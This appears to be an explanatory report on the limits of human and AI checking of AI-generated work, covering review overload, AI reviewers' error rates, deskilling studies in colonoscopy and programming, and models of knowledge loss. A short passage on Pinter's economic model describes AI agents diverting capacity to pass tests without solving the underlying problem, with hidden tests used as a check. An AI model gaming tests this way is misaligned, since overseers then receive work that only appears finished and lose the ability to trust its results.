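An organisation that can't review everything can try to hire more reviewers. Naito calculates that if the amount of review work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by 2.6 years. The organisation would then have to double the number again to gain another 2.6 years.

Slowing the growth of submissions has a lasting effect, but adding reviewers can delay overload for longer at first. If review capacity is 50% above the current workload and submissions grow by 30% a year, reviewers are overloaded after about 1.5 years. Halving the growth rate extends this to 2.9 years, while doubling the staff extends it to 4.2. A binding limit on submissions prevents overload, provided that each submission doesn't become harder to review.

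Scientific venues have begun to limit submissions. In October 2025, arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. Kuhle and Naito link the decision to a surge of AI-assisted submissions. Naito reports that arXiv also limited each person to two submissions a month in 2026.

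The 2025 rule protects arXiv's moderators but passes the work on to journals and conferences, which are also short of reviewers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) reports that the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 received 19,814 submissions and needed about 80,000 reviews. A monthly limit avoids this problem but ignores quality, so it can delay a productive researcher's good papers as well as someone else's poor ones.

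The number of submissions is also a poor guide to how much work they take to review. Naito proposes limiting total review time instead, estimated from things a computer can count, such as a patent application's pages, claims and cited documents. Submissions above the limit would wait. Nobody would need to judge their content at this stage, which would save reviewers' time and avoid relying on an AI system's judgement.

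In simulations using assumed figures, this design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding capacity alone. In most runs, the advantage disappeared if the effect wore off within about six years. Naito acknowledges that waiting burdens some people more than others and can deny people timely access.

Achim considers charging a submission fee that depends on how ambitious researchers claim their work is. In an example with two types of researcher, such fees can undo the damage from imitation once work is easy enough to produce. They would work less well if many good researchers couldn't afford them.

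A firm can limit its output according to how much of it people understand. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors select a piece of AI research work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If they can't, work on it stops until they can, and repeated failures have wider consequences. Since auditors examine only a sample, the procedure takes less time than reviewing everything. It is still a proposal, but unlike a target for merged changes, it would make output depend on human understanding.

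### Making work cheaper to check

In Kuhle's model, halving the attention each check takes has the same effect on who gets checked as doubling the attention available. To reduce the attention needed to check scientific papers, Ma suggests accompanying them with "blueprints" that set out their claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions as a network. Links show which evidence supports which claim and which claims conflict, so a reader who doubts one step can examine it on its own.

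The idea of a blueprint comes from mathematics, where large groups have divided a long proof into short pieces that people can work on separately. Mathematicians can use software to confirm each piece. Most sciences have no equivalent, so in those fields a blueprint makes an argument easier to inspect but doesn't prove it.

If a blueprint takes an author four hours and saves each of 20 readers half an hour, her field gains six hours overall, though she loses four. Few authors will make that effort unless journals require or reward it.

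AI could also prepare blueprints, but it might produce a convincing network of claims as easily as a convincing paper. Somebody would still have to judge whether the evidence supports the claim. The physicians in the dermatology experiment often got this wrong, even when they had only a short passage to read.

Ma doubts that better AI will solve the problem without such changes. Paper mills, which produce papers for sale, can keep using cheap, unreliable systems as long as journals and employers reward plausible work. Better AI also lets one person produce many more papers, each of which still needs to be checked.

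### Having AI check AI

Many reviewers are already AI systems. On the popular GitHub projects that Duma and colleagues studied, AI agents wrote 72% of the 39,122 review comments on code written by agents. Naito cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI. Whether AI reviewers add to checking capacity depends on how many errors they find, how much correct work they reject, and whether they make the same mistakes as the system they check.

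AI can find errors very reliably when it is shown the evidence. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five language models a user's request, such as one for a good French restaurant on a small budget, along with an assistant's recommendation and customer reviews. Some recommendations failed one of the user's requirements, and one of the reviews always revealed the failure. The models rejected 99% to 100% of the faulty recommendations and named the unmet requirement in 98% of those rejections.

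Some of the models also rejected much of the correct work. The researchers added an account of how carefully the assistant had supposedly checked its answer, and made it more detailed in some versions. The extra detail made some models more suspicious, although the researchers had expected that it might make them too trusting. In the worst case, a model's false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%. Labelling each customer review with the restaurant's name greatly reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The extra detail hardly affected two models from Anthropic.

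A firm gains little from an AI checker that rejects most correct work, because people then have to review the rejections. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend judging AI checkers by their false alarms as well as their accuracy.

AI reviewers found far fewer errors when they had to search a whole scientific paper. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, for example by changing a figure in the introduction so that it contradicted the results. Two AI models caught 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when told to cross-check the paper. Neither caught any of the errors that reversed the direction of a trend. They also gave average scores between 7.0 and 8.1 to groups of papers that human reviewers had scored between 3.4 and 6.8.

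Both models were openly available and older than the current generation, and newer systems may do much better. The study didn't test human reviewers on the planted errors, so it doesn't show whether people would have caught more. But it suggests that an AI checker's near-perfect results on a page of evidence are a poor guide to how it will perform on a long document.

Another problem is that AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. Kuhle cites Kim and colleagues, who studied more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated, even between models from different companies.

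Suppose an AI system gets 5% of drafts wrong, and a second system that checks them misses 20% of the errors. If the second system is equally likely to miss an error whatever its source, 1% of drafts still go out wrong. Now suppose half the errors come from a false belief that both systems share. The second system misses all of those and 20% of the rest, so 3% of drafts go out wrong. A test using errors that people planted might still show a catch rate of 80%, because planted errors needn't resemble the ones that come from the shared belief.

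### When a whole literature copies one AI

Shared errors can also distort what readers learn from many papers at once. A reader without time to read a hundred papers may ask an AI system what most of them conclude. If the authors worked independently and were right more often than not, the majority is very likely to be right, even if many of the papers are wrong.

Kuhle shows how copying undermines this. Some authors investigate a yes-or-no question for themselves and are right with probability q. The rest, a share s of all papers, adopt one AI system's answer. When the AI is wrong, only the independent authors can be right, so correct papers make up q(1 − s) of the total. They form a majority only if s is below

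1 − 1/(2q)

If independent authors are right 80% of the time, a summary that reports the majority answer will repeat an AI's mistake once more than 37.5% of papers copy it. Suppose there are 1,000 papers. If 300 copy the mistake, about 560 of the other 700 are correct, and the summary gives the right answer. If 400 copy it, only about 480 are correct, and the summary is wrong.

Above the threshold, the summary is exactly as reliable as the AI. If the AI is right 95% of the time, so is the summary, whereas with less copying and enough papers, the summary would almost certainly be right. Everyone who relies on it makes the same mistakes, and more papers of the same kind won't correct them.

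The threshold applies to papers that adopt the AI's answer without independent work, not to those whose authors used AI to improve their wording. If AI-written papers adopt the AI's answer only half the time and otherwise reach independent conclusions, their share can rise to 75% before the summary fails. Kuhle also assumes that the independent authors' errors are unrelated. If they all used the same flawed dataset, a majority could be wrong even without AI.

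AI peer review lowers the share of papers that must copy a wrong AI for its error to prevail. If an AI referee accepts every paper that agrees with it and half of those that don't, this threshold falls from 37.5% to about 17%. If it accepts only 20% of the papers that disagree, the error can prevail even when nobody copies the AI. Out of 1,000 independent papers, about 800 correctly contradict the AI and 200 share its error. The referee accepts all 200 of the wrong papers but only 160 of the correct ones.

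Kuhle proposes letting summaries draw on papers that no referee has filtered, such as preprints. This restores the 37.5% threshold but can't raise it further. Kuhle points out that arXiv's 2025 rule works against this remedy by bringing back the referees' filter. The harm is probably limited, because the rule covers review articles and position papers, and researchers can still post original findings that contradict the consensus.

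### Whether firms check too little

Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will put too much unchecked work into use. A firm keeps the gains from faster output, while its customers or the public bear much of the harm when something fails. Competitors that skip checks put pressure on it to do the same. Catalini told Murray that the result is hidden risk that will eventually "come due". He cited the 2010 flash crash, when automated trading systems failed in ways that people didn't fully understand. The crash shows that the danger is real, but it doesn't show how often firms check too little.

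*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) gives a condition for whether a seller checks too little or too much. A seller adds checks until the next one would cost it as much as it gains. This is too little if further checks would bring buyers and others an overall benefit that they don't pay the seller for, and too much if further checks would harm them overall. For example, a firm would skip an extra hour of checking that costs it $100 and saves it $80. That hour would be worth spending if it also saved customers $50, but might not be if it delayed a product they urgently need.

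Economists have since built models in which either outcome is possible. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) studies firms whose AI agents divert some of their computing capacity from useful work, for instance to passing tests without solving the underlying problem. Owners can pay for checks, such as hidden tests, that make this less rewarding for the agents.

A firm that does more checking gets more useful work from its AI agent. But when all firms check more, they produce more and compete for the same workers, so wages rise. This makes useful AI work less profitable, which restores some of the agents' incentive to divert capacity. Each firm ignores this effect on the others and may therefore buy too much checking. If diverted capacity also raises the risk of an economy-wide loss, firms ignore a benefit of checking as well, and whether they buy too much or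 too little depends on which effect is larger.

*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) finds that people who judge AI-assisted work, such as employers reading applications, may also buy too much or too little checking capacity. More checking can lead the people being judged to spend more on impressing the employer or other judge, who then assesses them better, but society gains nothing overall. Achim likewise finds that volunteers may do more or less reviewing than would be best, given the time it takes them.

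These models show what can happen under chosen assumptions, not how much checking real firms do. They weaken the claim that firms always check too little, but not the argument that firms check too little when most of the harm from errors falls on people outside the firm. Outsiders bear a larger share of the harm from a flaw in widely used software or a false result in medicine than from an error in a firm's internal report.

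Pinter also finds that moving a little money from AI capacity to checking makes people better off, even when additional spending on checking alone would not. The risk of a common loss falls, and useful output stays about the same at first because better control makes up for the smaller capacity. Murray draws similar advice from Catalini and colleagues, which is to expand automation only as fast as people can come to trust it.

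## How relying on AI changes the skills that checking needs

More hours of review help little if the reviewers can't recognise an error. The programmer who found the flaw in the payment repair knew how payments fail. If AI systems handle such faults from now on, she may become slower to suspect them, and a graduate who joins the shop next year may never learn to.

The programmer would be losing an ability through lack of practice, which is skill erosion, while the graduate would never have acquired it. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a 2026 position paper of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, warns of "never-skilling" when clinicians rely on AI before they have mastered the basics. To detect erosion, researchers have to compare a person's unaided work with what she could do before, but to detect never-skilling, they have to compare beginners who had AI with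 beginners who didn't.

Bainbridge worried in 1983 that an operator who only watches an automated plant gets out of practice at running it. She also worried that later generations of supervisors would lack the experience that those of her day had gained by running their plants by hand.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of skill erosion comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Her adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one, and higher rates are associated with better protection against cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on her screen in real time.

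*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. A trial there switched the AI on or off according to the date, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI's arrival, to allow time for doctors to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

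| Examinations | Number | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). They found adenomas in 145 of the 648 later patients, compared with about 184 if they had kept to their earlier rate. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age, sex and symptoms.

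The rate of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about six per hundred examinations. This is only mildly reassuring, because with so few of them the true rate could have fallen or risen by about half.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was on. If Budzyń and colleagues are right, the doctors may have mainly lost a habit of searching, rather than knowledge of what an adenoma looks like.

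### Other explanations for the fall

After AI arrived, the date of each examination determined whether it used AI, but nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without it. Any other change between autumn and winter could therefore explain the decline.

Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for people on their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and the patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas to find. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which could strongly affect how much they found. She also thinks the adjustments probably didn't remove all the differences between the two groups of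 patients. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London gives a similar warning in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

The Polish doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients with AI than they had without it a few months earlier, although this difference could be due to chance. By contrast, in a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials cited in the study, AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of that advantage may have come from doctors doing worse on the trial examinations without AI. But an influx of healthier patients or a rushed winter would also have lowered the Polish doctors' detection rates, both with AI and without it.

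The fall was also uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women among the 19 doctors, and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men. The five women therefore account for about two thirds of the drop in detections. Unusually high rates often fall on their own, and the researchers accept that this may explain the large drops at the two centres with the highest starting rates. It would explain the overall fall only if the group's starting rate that autumn had also been unusually high.

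### Later studies of colonoscopy

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies performed by 13 Norwegian doctors. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having previously done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

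| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors hardly changed. Three found growths less often at the end than at the start, and three more often. The inexperienced doctors did better while they had AI. Afterwards, their rate was almost the same as at the start when adjusted for differences between the patients they had seen. The unadjusted rate was higher.

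The trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill. Within its margin of error, the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in Poland. For the inexperienced doctors, an average of about 17 months passed between the first and last phases, and what they learned from ordinary work in that time could have hidden a loss.

Pedersen and colleagues propose that erosion is temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. But Okumura and colleagues' *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no decline among doctors who worked both with and without AI in the same period. One centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates maintained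 them, and those who had started with low rates showed no significant change. Three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, so this study could also have missed some erosion.

*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), the largest study, covers hospitals for US veterans, some of which were randomly selected to receive AI. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 sites with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 others. Patients at the sites with AI were better off on this measure, even if using AI weakened their doctors' unaided skills, which the study did not test. Those skills still matter because only the doctor can find a growth that the software fails to mark.

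One study of colonoscopy has found a fall in detection without AI, and two have not. Even a clear answer would not easily apply to other work. A doctor using AI still performs the whole examination and looks at every image, while a programmer who receives a finished bug fix may skip most of the work of finding the cause. If skills erode through lack of practice, the programmer is probably at greater risk.

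### What is known outside colonoscopy

Evidence from other fields is mostly about what people expect or believe. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians and found only the Polish study. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a 2026 survey, found substantial concern among lung specialists from ten countries, but most of them worked where AI was still rare, and the survey did not measure their performance.

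Many programmers say AI has expanded what they can do. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI had made possible for them. The most common theme, at 45%, was doing familiar work faster, but 36.9% described work that had previously been beyond their reach, and some said they had learned new skills. AI may well help people learn by giving them harder problems to work on. But someone who completes an unfamiliar task with AI can easily believe she has learned to do it, so her own report is weak evidence that she has. Experiments can test whether people have learned a task by having them do it again without AI.

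### Learning something new with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran an experiment for Anthropic, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. Programmers worked on tasks using Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them. Some had an AI assistant and others did not, and all then took a quiz on what they had learned.

According to Anthropic, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The tasks took about 23 minutes with AI and 25 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The largest gap in scores was on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails, which is a skill people need to check AI-generated code.

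The Decoder reports that the programmers who worked by hand ran into more of the errors typical of Trio, which apparently helped them understand how the library works. Those who used the AI assistant met fewer of these errors and so had less practice tracing them. Among the AI users, programmers who asked about concepts, or used the assistant in other ways that kept them thinking, retained more than those who handed over the task. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who retained more may simply have been keener to learn.

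*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger groups on simpler tasks. In the first experiment, people solved 12 fraction problems, either alone or with help from GPT-5. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had been given AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

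Part of that gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could meet that threshold by using AI. In a second experiment, they selected people using a test taken beforehand, and the gap shrank to 6 percentage points. The table gives the results on the final three problems.

| Group in the second experiment | Problems solved | Problems skipped |
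|---|---|---|
| Worked alone | 77% | 7% |
| Had AI, everyone | 71% | 10% |
| Had AI, used it mainly for answers | 65% | 13% |
| Had AI, used it for hints or clarification | 76% | 5% |
| Had AI, reported not using it | 89% | 7% |

The loss was concentrated among people who had asked for answers, and they were the majority. People who had AI but ignored it did better than those who had none, though they can't have learned anything from it. They were probably more able or more determined from the start, even though the groups had done about equally well on the easy problems beforehand. The same kind of difference could explain some of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers, so the result doesn't show that hints are safe.

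A study by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, summarised by Liu and colleagues, provides better evidence on this point. High school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, but a version designed to guide them like a tutor partly prevented the harm. The study's design determined which type of help students received.

The fraction experiments lasted about 15 minutes, and participants earned nothing extra for right answers. Someone who has just had an assistant may not bother with the last three problems, but that is weak evidence of what she will be able to do next month. The results still suggest how never-skilling could begin, because the people who asked for answers had missed most of their practice and were also less willing to start.

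### The essay-writing study

A widely reported study by Kosmyna and colleagues seems to show the effect in the brain. Participants wrote essays with a language model or unaided while electroencephalography (EEG) recorded their brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. Those who used the model showed less coordinated activity between parts of the brain, and most could not quote from their own essays. When they later wrote without the model, they did worse than people who had never used it.

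*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) treats this as weak evidence. The study was small and short, and its essay task was unlike ordinary work. Neuroscientists also dispute whether weaker connectivity indicates any impairment. A person who lets a model write her essay does less of the work, so one would expect less of the associated brain activity during the task. The recordings don't show whether she has become less capable. The worse essays participants wrote afterwards are more relevant, but nobody knows how long that effect lasts or whether it would appear among professionals.

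### The missing junior loop

Catalini and colleagues argue that these individual losses would add up across a profession. People become experts partly by doing routine work, so a firm that gives this work to AI also stops training its future checkers. They call this the "missing junior loop".

A simple version of the idea treats expertise as a stock that education and practice build up together and that decays without them. Let S be the stock, E the amount of education, P the amount of practice and δ (delta) the share of the stock that is lost each year. Then

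S next year = (1 − δ) × S + E^0.3 × P^0.7

In the long run, the stock of expertise settles at the level where yearly gains equal yearly losses, which is E^0.3 × P^0.7 / δ. Halving practice multiplies this level by 0.5^0.7, or about 0.62, so the profession ends up with about 38% less expertise. The exponent of 0.7 is illustrative and doesn't come from data. With an exponent of 0.3 for practice, the loss would be about 19%.

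Expertise declines slowly when people practice less. If 10% of expertise disappears each year, halving practice lowers the stock of expertise by about 4% after one year, 16% after five and 25% after ten. A firm that stops training beginners could therefore run for years on the experts it already has, much as Bainbridge's automated plants did, before it noticed a shortage of people who can check AI-generated work.

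In this example, making up for the lost practice would take about five times as much education. That figure also depends on the chosen exponents, but more schooling is a poor substitute whenever practice counts for much more than education.

Catalini and colleagues think expertise is shrinking among senior professionals too. In what they call the "codifier's curse", experts write down what they know, firms use it to train AI systems, and the systems then replace the experts. Some developers in Choudhuri's survey do turn their unwritten knowledge into instructions and standards for AI. Choudhuri sees a more hopeful possibility, that developers' judgement improves as they spell it out.

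*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Enrique Ide, 2025) models how automation affects the skills that one generation of workers passes to the next. In the model, beginners do entry-level work with experienced people and so learn skills that are hard to write down. Automating that work raises output now, but the next generation learns less and has less to pass on. Firms automate more entry-level work than is best for society because much of this loss falls on others later.

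### Jobs for beginners

If firms are already replacing beginners with AI, the effect should be visible in employment data. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford reported in *No Widespread Displacement* that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find that AI was displacing workers in general.

Remote work, rather than AI, may explain the gap. Many of the jobs exposed to AI are desk jobs that people can do from home, and beginners are harder to train when their colleagues are elsewhere. Firms that moved to remote work may therefore have cut back on beginners regardless of AI. Comparing equally exposed jobs with and without remote work would help separate the two explanations.

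A young person who doesn't get the job misses the practice whatever the reason, so the size of the gap affects the supply of future checkers more than its cause does. But the remedy depends on the cause, because bringing people back to the office would do little if AI has taken over the tasks they used to learn from.

### Whether reviewing teaches as much as producing

Beginners might still learn enough by reviewing AI work instead of producing their own. None of the experiments above compared what one group learned by writing code with what another learned by reviewing it, but several of the results suggest that reviewing teaches less per task, especially to beginners.

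Someone who writes code by hand takes wrong turns and finds out why they were wrong, while a reviewer usually sees only the finished version. If an AI system makes an error in one of every hundred drafts, a beginner who reviews five drafts each workday encounters an error about once a month, and she may not notice it. She therefore gets little practice in telling good work from bad.

The Norwegian colonoscopy trial roughly tests whether doctors learn by watching AI. The AI marked growths for inexperienced doctors over dozens of examinations, which might have taught them what to look for. But they did no better after the AI was removed than before it was introduced, even after adjustment for differences between their patients. Some doctors performed few examinations after the AI was removed, so the trial could have missed a modest gain.

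Reviewing code exposes a programmer to more cases than writing it does. If a repair takes an hour to write and 15 minutes to review, she can review four in the time it takes to write one. Even if each review taught her only a third as much as writing a repair, she would learn more per hour by reviewing. That is plausible for an experienced programmer who reads closely and asks herself how she would have solved the problem. A beginner has no solution of her own to compare with the code, and under time pressure she may approve it without learning anything.

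### Practice without AI

The most direct remedy is to have people do some of the work unaided. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* recommends periodic "AI-off" practice for clinicians, and Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in every shift.

Nobody knows how much practice without AI is enough to maintain a skill. The Polish doctors did almost half of their examinations without AI after it arrived, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If the rate fell because their skills eroded, that much practice was not enough to prevent it. The study doesn't show whether practice helps if the cause was instead busier schedules or different patients.

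Practising without AI can also harm the people the work is for. AI raised adenoma detection by about 4 percentage points at the veterans' hospitals. If doctors there switched it off for one examination in ten, about four patients in every thousand might leave with an adenoma that AI would have helped to find. Professionals can avoid this harm when they can work on a case first and see the AI's answer afterwards, as with a scan or a faulty program. They then get practice and immediate feedback, and nobody loses the benefit of the AI.

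Beginners probably need more unaided work than experts do, since they are building a skill rather than maintaining one. A firm could keep some simple repairs for them even though AI would be cheaper, but if they leave, the firm will have paid for training that benefits their next employer.

### Simulation

Simulated cases don't put customers or patients at risk. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to supply them, and hope that such "synthetic practice" will let people master a field faster than routine work did. For example, an AI system could generate a hundred payment faults of increasing difficulty, with the answer to each, and a beginner could work through in weeks the kinds of faults her senior colleagues met over years.

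This is a forecast, and the value of the practice depends on the cases used. Bainbridge warned that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. If AI writes the cases, it may leave out the kinds of fault it overlooks in its own work, so beginners would get no practice on the errors that most need a human checker. Errors that reached customers would make better cases, though a firm has fewer of them.

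Simulation also takes working time and produces nothing the firm can sell. In the formula above, a beginner whose practice has halved could replace the lost hours with an equal number of simulated ones if she learns as much from them as from real ones. If she learns half as much, she needs twice as many. The errors that firms plant to measure their checkers could also train them, if each checker learns straight away which ones she missed.

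### Making the beginner explain

Before approving an AI-generated answer, a senior colleague can ask a beginner to explain, without consulting the AI, why it works and when it would fail. This pushes the beginner towards the conceptual questions that were associated with better learning in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, and the exercise uses work that the firm needs anyway.

No trial described here tested this kind of review, so the case for it is indirect. It would also take time from people who already have too little. A senior programmer who hears two 15-minute explanations a week from each of five beginners spends two and a half hours a week listening. Beginners can also memorise an AI system's explanation, so the questions need to cover things it doesn't, such as what would happen with a different payment company.

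An examination without AI would give beginners another reason to practise, and employers could use it to check for skills that finished work can't reveal. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, points out that two programmers can produce the same output with AI even if one has learned from it and the other has used it instead of practising. Yao followed 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces, where nobody enforces limits on AI, and checked which of them reached two international contests where AI is banned and contestants are supervised in person. The results are consistent with the qualifying rounds selecting those who had used AI to support their practice and excluding those who had used it as a substitute. The study is observational, and contest programmers are an unusual group.

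Such contests also test whether a person can write a program alone, which is not quite the skill a checker needs. An employer hiring a checker could give candidates an AI-written draft with a planted error and ask them to say what is wrong with it without AI help.

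## The economic model linking individual effort to shared knowledge

A professional who lets an AI system work out her cases loses practice, and her field loses whatever others would have learned from her. Acemoglu and colleagues modelled the loss to the field in a February 2026 working paper that had not been peer reviewed. In their model, AI advice helps each person who receives it, but general knowledge shrinks over time and can, under some conditions, disappear. The model is purely theoretical, with no numbers estimated from data.

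### One effort, two kinds of knowledge

Each person in the model has to be right about both a general fact that matters to everyone and a fact about her own case. Being right about her own case is worth nothing if she is wrong about the general fact.

She chooses how much effort to put into learning. The effort improves her knowledge of her own case and adds a little to the general knowledge that everyone later shares. She ignores that addition, called the learning externality, because it is too small to affect her noticeably.

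In the model, AI gives a person advice about her own case. The more accurate the advice, the less she gains by working the case out herself. More general knowledge, by contrast, increases what she gains from that work.

She increases her effort until a little more would cost her as much as it gains her:

G(X) × m = e^(α − 1)

Here e is her effort, X is the stock of general knowledge, and G(X) is the probability that she gets the general fact right. When she gets it right, the gain from a little more work on her own case is m, which more accurate AI lowers. The right-hand side is the cost of a little more effort, and α (alpha), which is greater than 1, determines how steeply that cost rises.

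### How the stock of general knowledge changes

General knowledge goes out of date because the world changes. New diseases appear, and payment companies redesign their systems. The model therefore measures X as a precision, which is one divided by the variance of people's best estimate of the general fact as it stands now. If X is zero, they know nothing about it. The stock changes from one period to the next according to

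X(t+1) = [Σ² + (X(t) + λIe)⁻¹]⁻¹

X(t) is the stock at the start of period t, and e is the effort each person makes. I is the size of the group that shares what its members learn, and λ (lambda) is how much a unit of effort adds to general knowledge, so λIe is the group's total contribution in the period. Σ² (sigma squared) is the variance of the change in the general fact before the next period, so it is larger in a fast-moving field. The exponent −1 means "one divided by".

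Suppose a period is a year, Σ² is 0.1, and people contribute 2 every year. If the stock starts the year at 3.58, their contribution raises it to 5.58. The remaining uncertainty is one divided by 5.58, or 0.179. A year of change adds 0.1, bringing the uncertainty to 0.279. One divided by 0.279 is 3.58 again, so the stock starts every year at the same level.

If people now contribute only 1 a year, the stock falls to 3.14 after one year and 2.93 after two, then settles near 2.70. The table gives the long-run stock for other fixed contributions and the probability of getting the general fact right, which in the model means estimating it to within one unit.

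| Fixed yearly contribution | Long-run stock | Probability of getting the general fact right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 | 94% |
| 1 | 2.70 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 67% |
| 0.01 | 0.31 | 42% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |

Halving the yearly contribution from 2 to 1 lowers the stock of knowledge by only a quarter, because a smaller stock takes less work to maintain. Keeping the stock at 3.58 takes a contribution of 2 a year, but keeping it at 1 takes only 0.11. Any fixed contribution, however small, therefore sustains some knowledge. The stock reaches zero only if people cut their effort further as knowledge falls.

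### When knowledge collapses

In the model, people cut their effort further when general knowledge is poor, because effort is then worth less. A programmer who knows little about how payments work gains little from studying one faulty payment. Whether this leads to collapse depends on how strongly effort responds to its payoff. When the payoff falls by 1%, effort falls by 1/(α − 1) percent, which is 2% if α is 1.5 and 4% if α is 1.25.

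If a stock that is already close to zero halves, the payoff from effort falls by about 29%, and the contribution needed to maintain the stock falls to a quarter of what it was. If the response is 2, people halve their effort, which is still more than enough, so the stock recovers. If the response is 6, they cut their effort to an eighth, which is too little, and the stock falls again. The dividing line is a response of 4, which corresponds to α = 1.25. When α is below 1.25, zero is locally stable, meaning that a small enough stock dwindles to nothing, but when α is above 1.25, even a tiny stock grows back.

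More accurate AI lowers the payoff from effort at every level of knowledge. In a simplified version of the model, people contribute k × G(X)^r each year, where r is how strongly effort responds to its payoff and k is what they would contribute if general knowledge were complete. More accurate AI lowers k. This version ignores that effort a person has already made reduces the value of making more. With Σ² at 0.1 as before, the long-run stock is as follows.

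| Contribution if general knowledge were complete (k) | Long-run stock when the response is 2 | Long-run stock when the response is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.04 | 3.67 |
| 2 | 3.40 | 2.83 |
| 1.5 | 2.97 | 2.18 |
| 1.2 | 2.66 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 2.42 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.63 | 0 |

When the response is 2, better AI lowers the stock gradually. When it is 6, the long-run stock declines to about 1 and then drops to zero, because no positive stock can sustain itself once k is below about 1.10. The AI accuracy at which k reaches that value is the model's threshold for complete collapse. Just past the threshold, the decline would be hard to notice, because with k at 1, a stock of 1 loses less than 1% in the following year.

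While AI accuracy is below the threshold, the outcome depends on the initial stock of general knowledge. With k at 1.2 and a response of 6, a stock that starts above about 0.63 ends up at 1.56, and one that starts below it falls to zero. More accurate AI raises this tipping point, so a field that starts with little general knowledge may lose it at a level of accuracy that wouldn't cause a collapse in a field that starts with more.

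A response below 4 rules out this kind of sudden collapse, but Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the stock of general knowledge still falls as AI becomes more accurate, and that it approaches zero as accuracy grows without limit.

### The best accuracy and the value of pooling

In the long run, more accurate AI improves people's decisions by giving them better advice about their own cases, but it also harms those decisions by reducing general knowledge. As accuracy rises, the benefit of further improvement shrinks because the advice is already good, while the harm grows because each further loss of general knowledge does more damage when little is left. Under a mild condition on how much people know about their own cases without effort or AI, long-run welfare rises with accuracy up to a point and falls beyond it.

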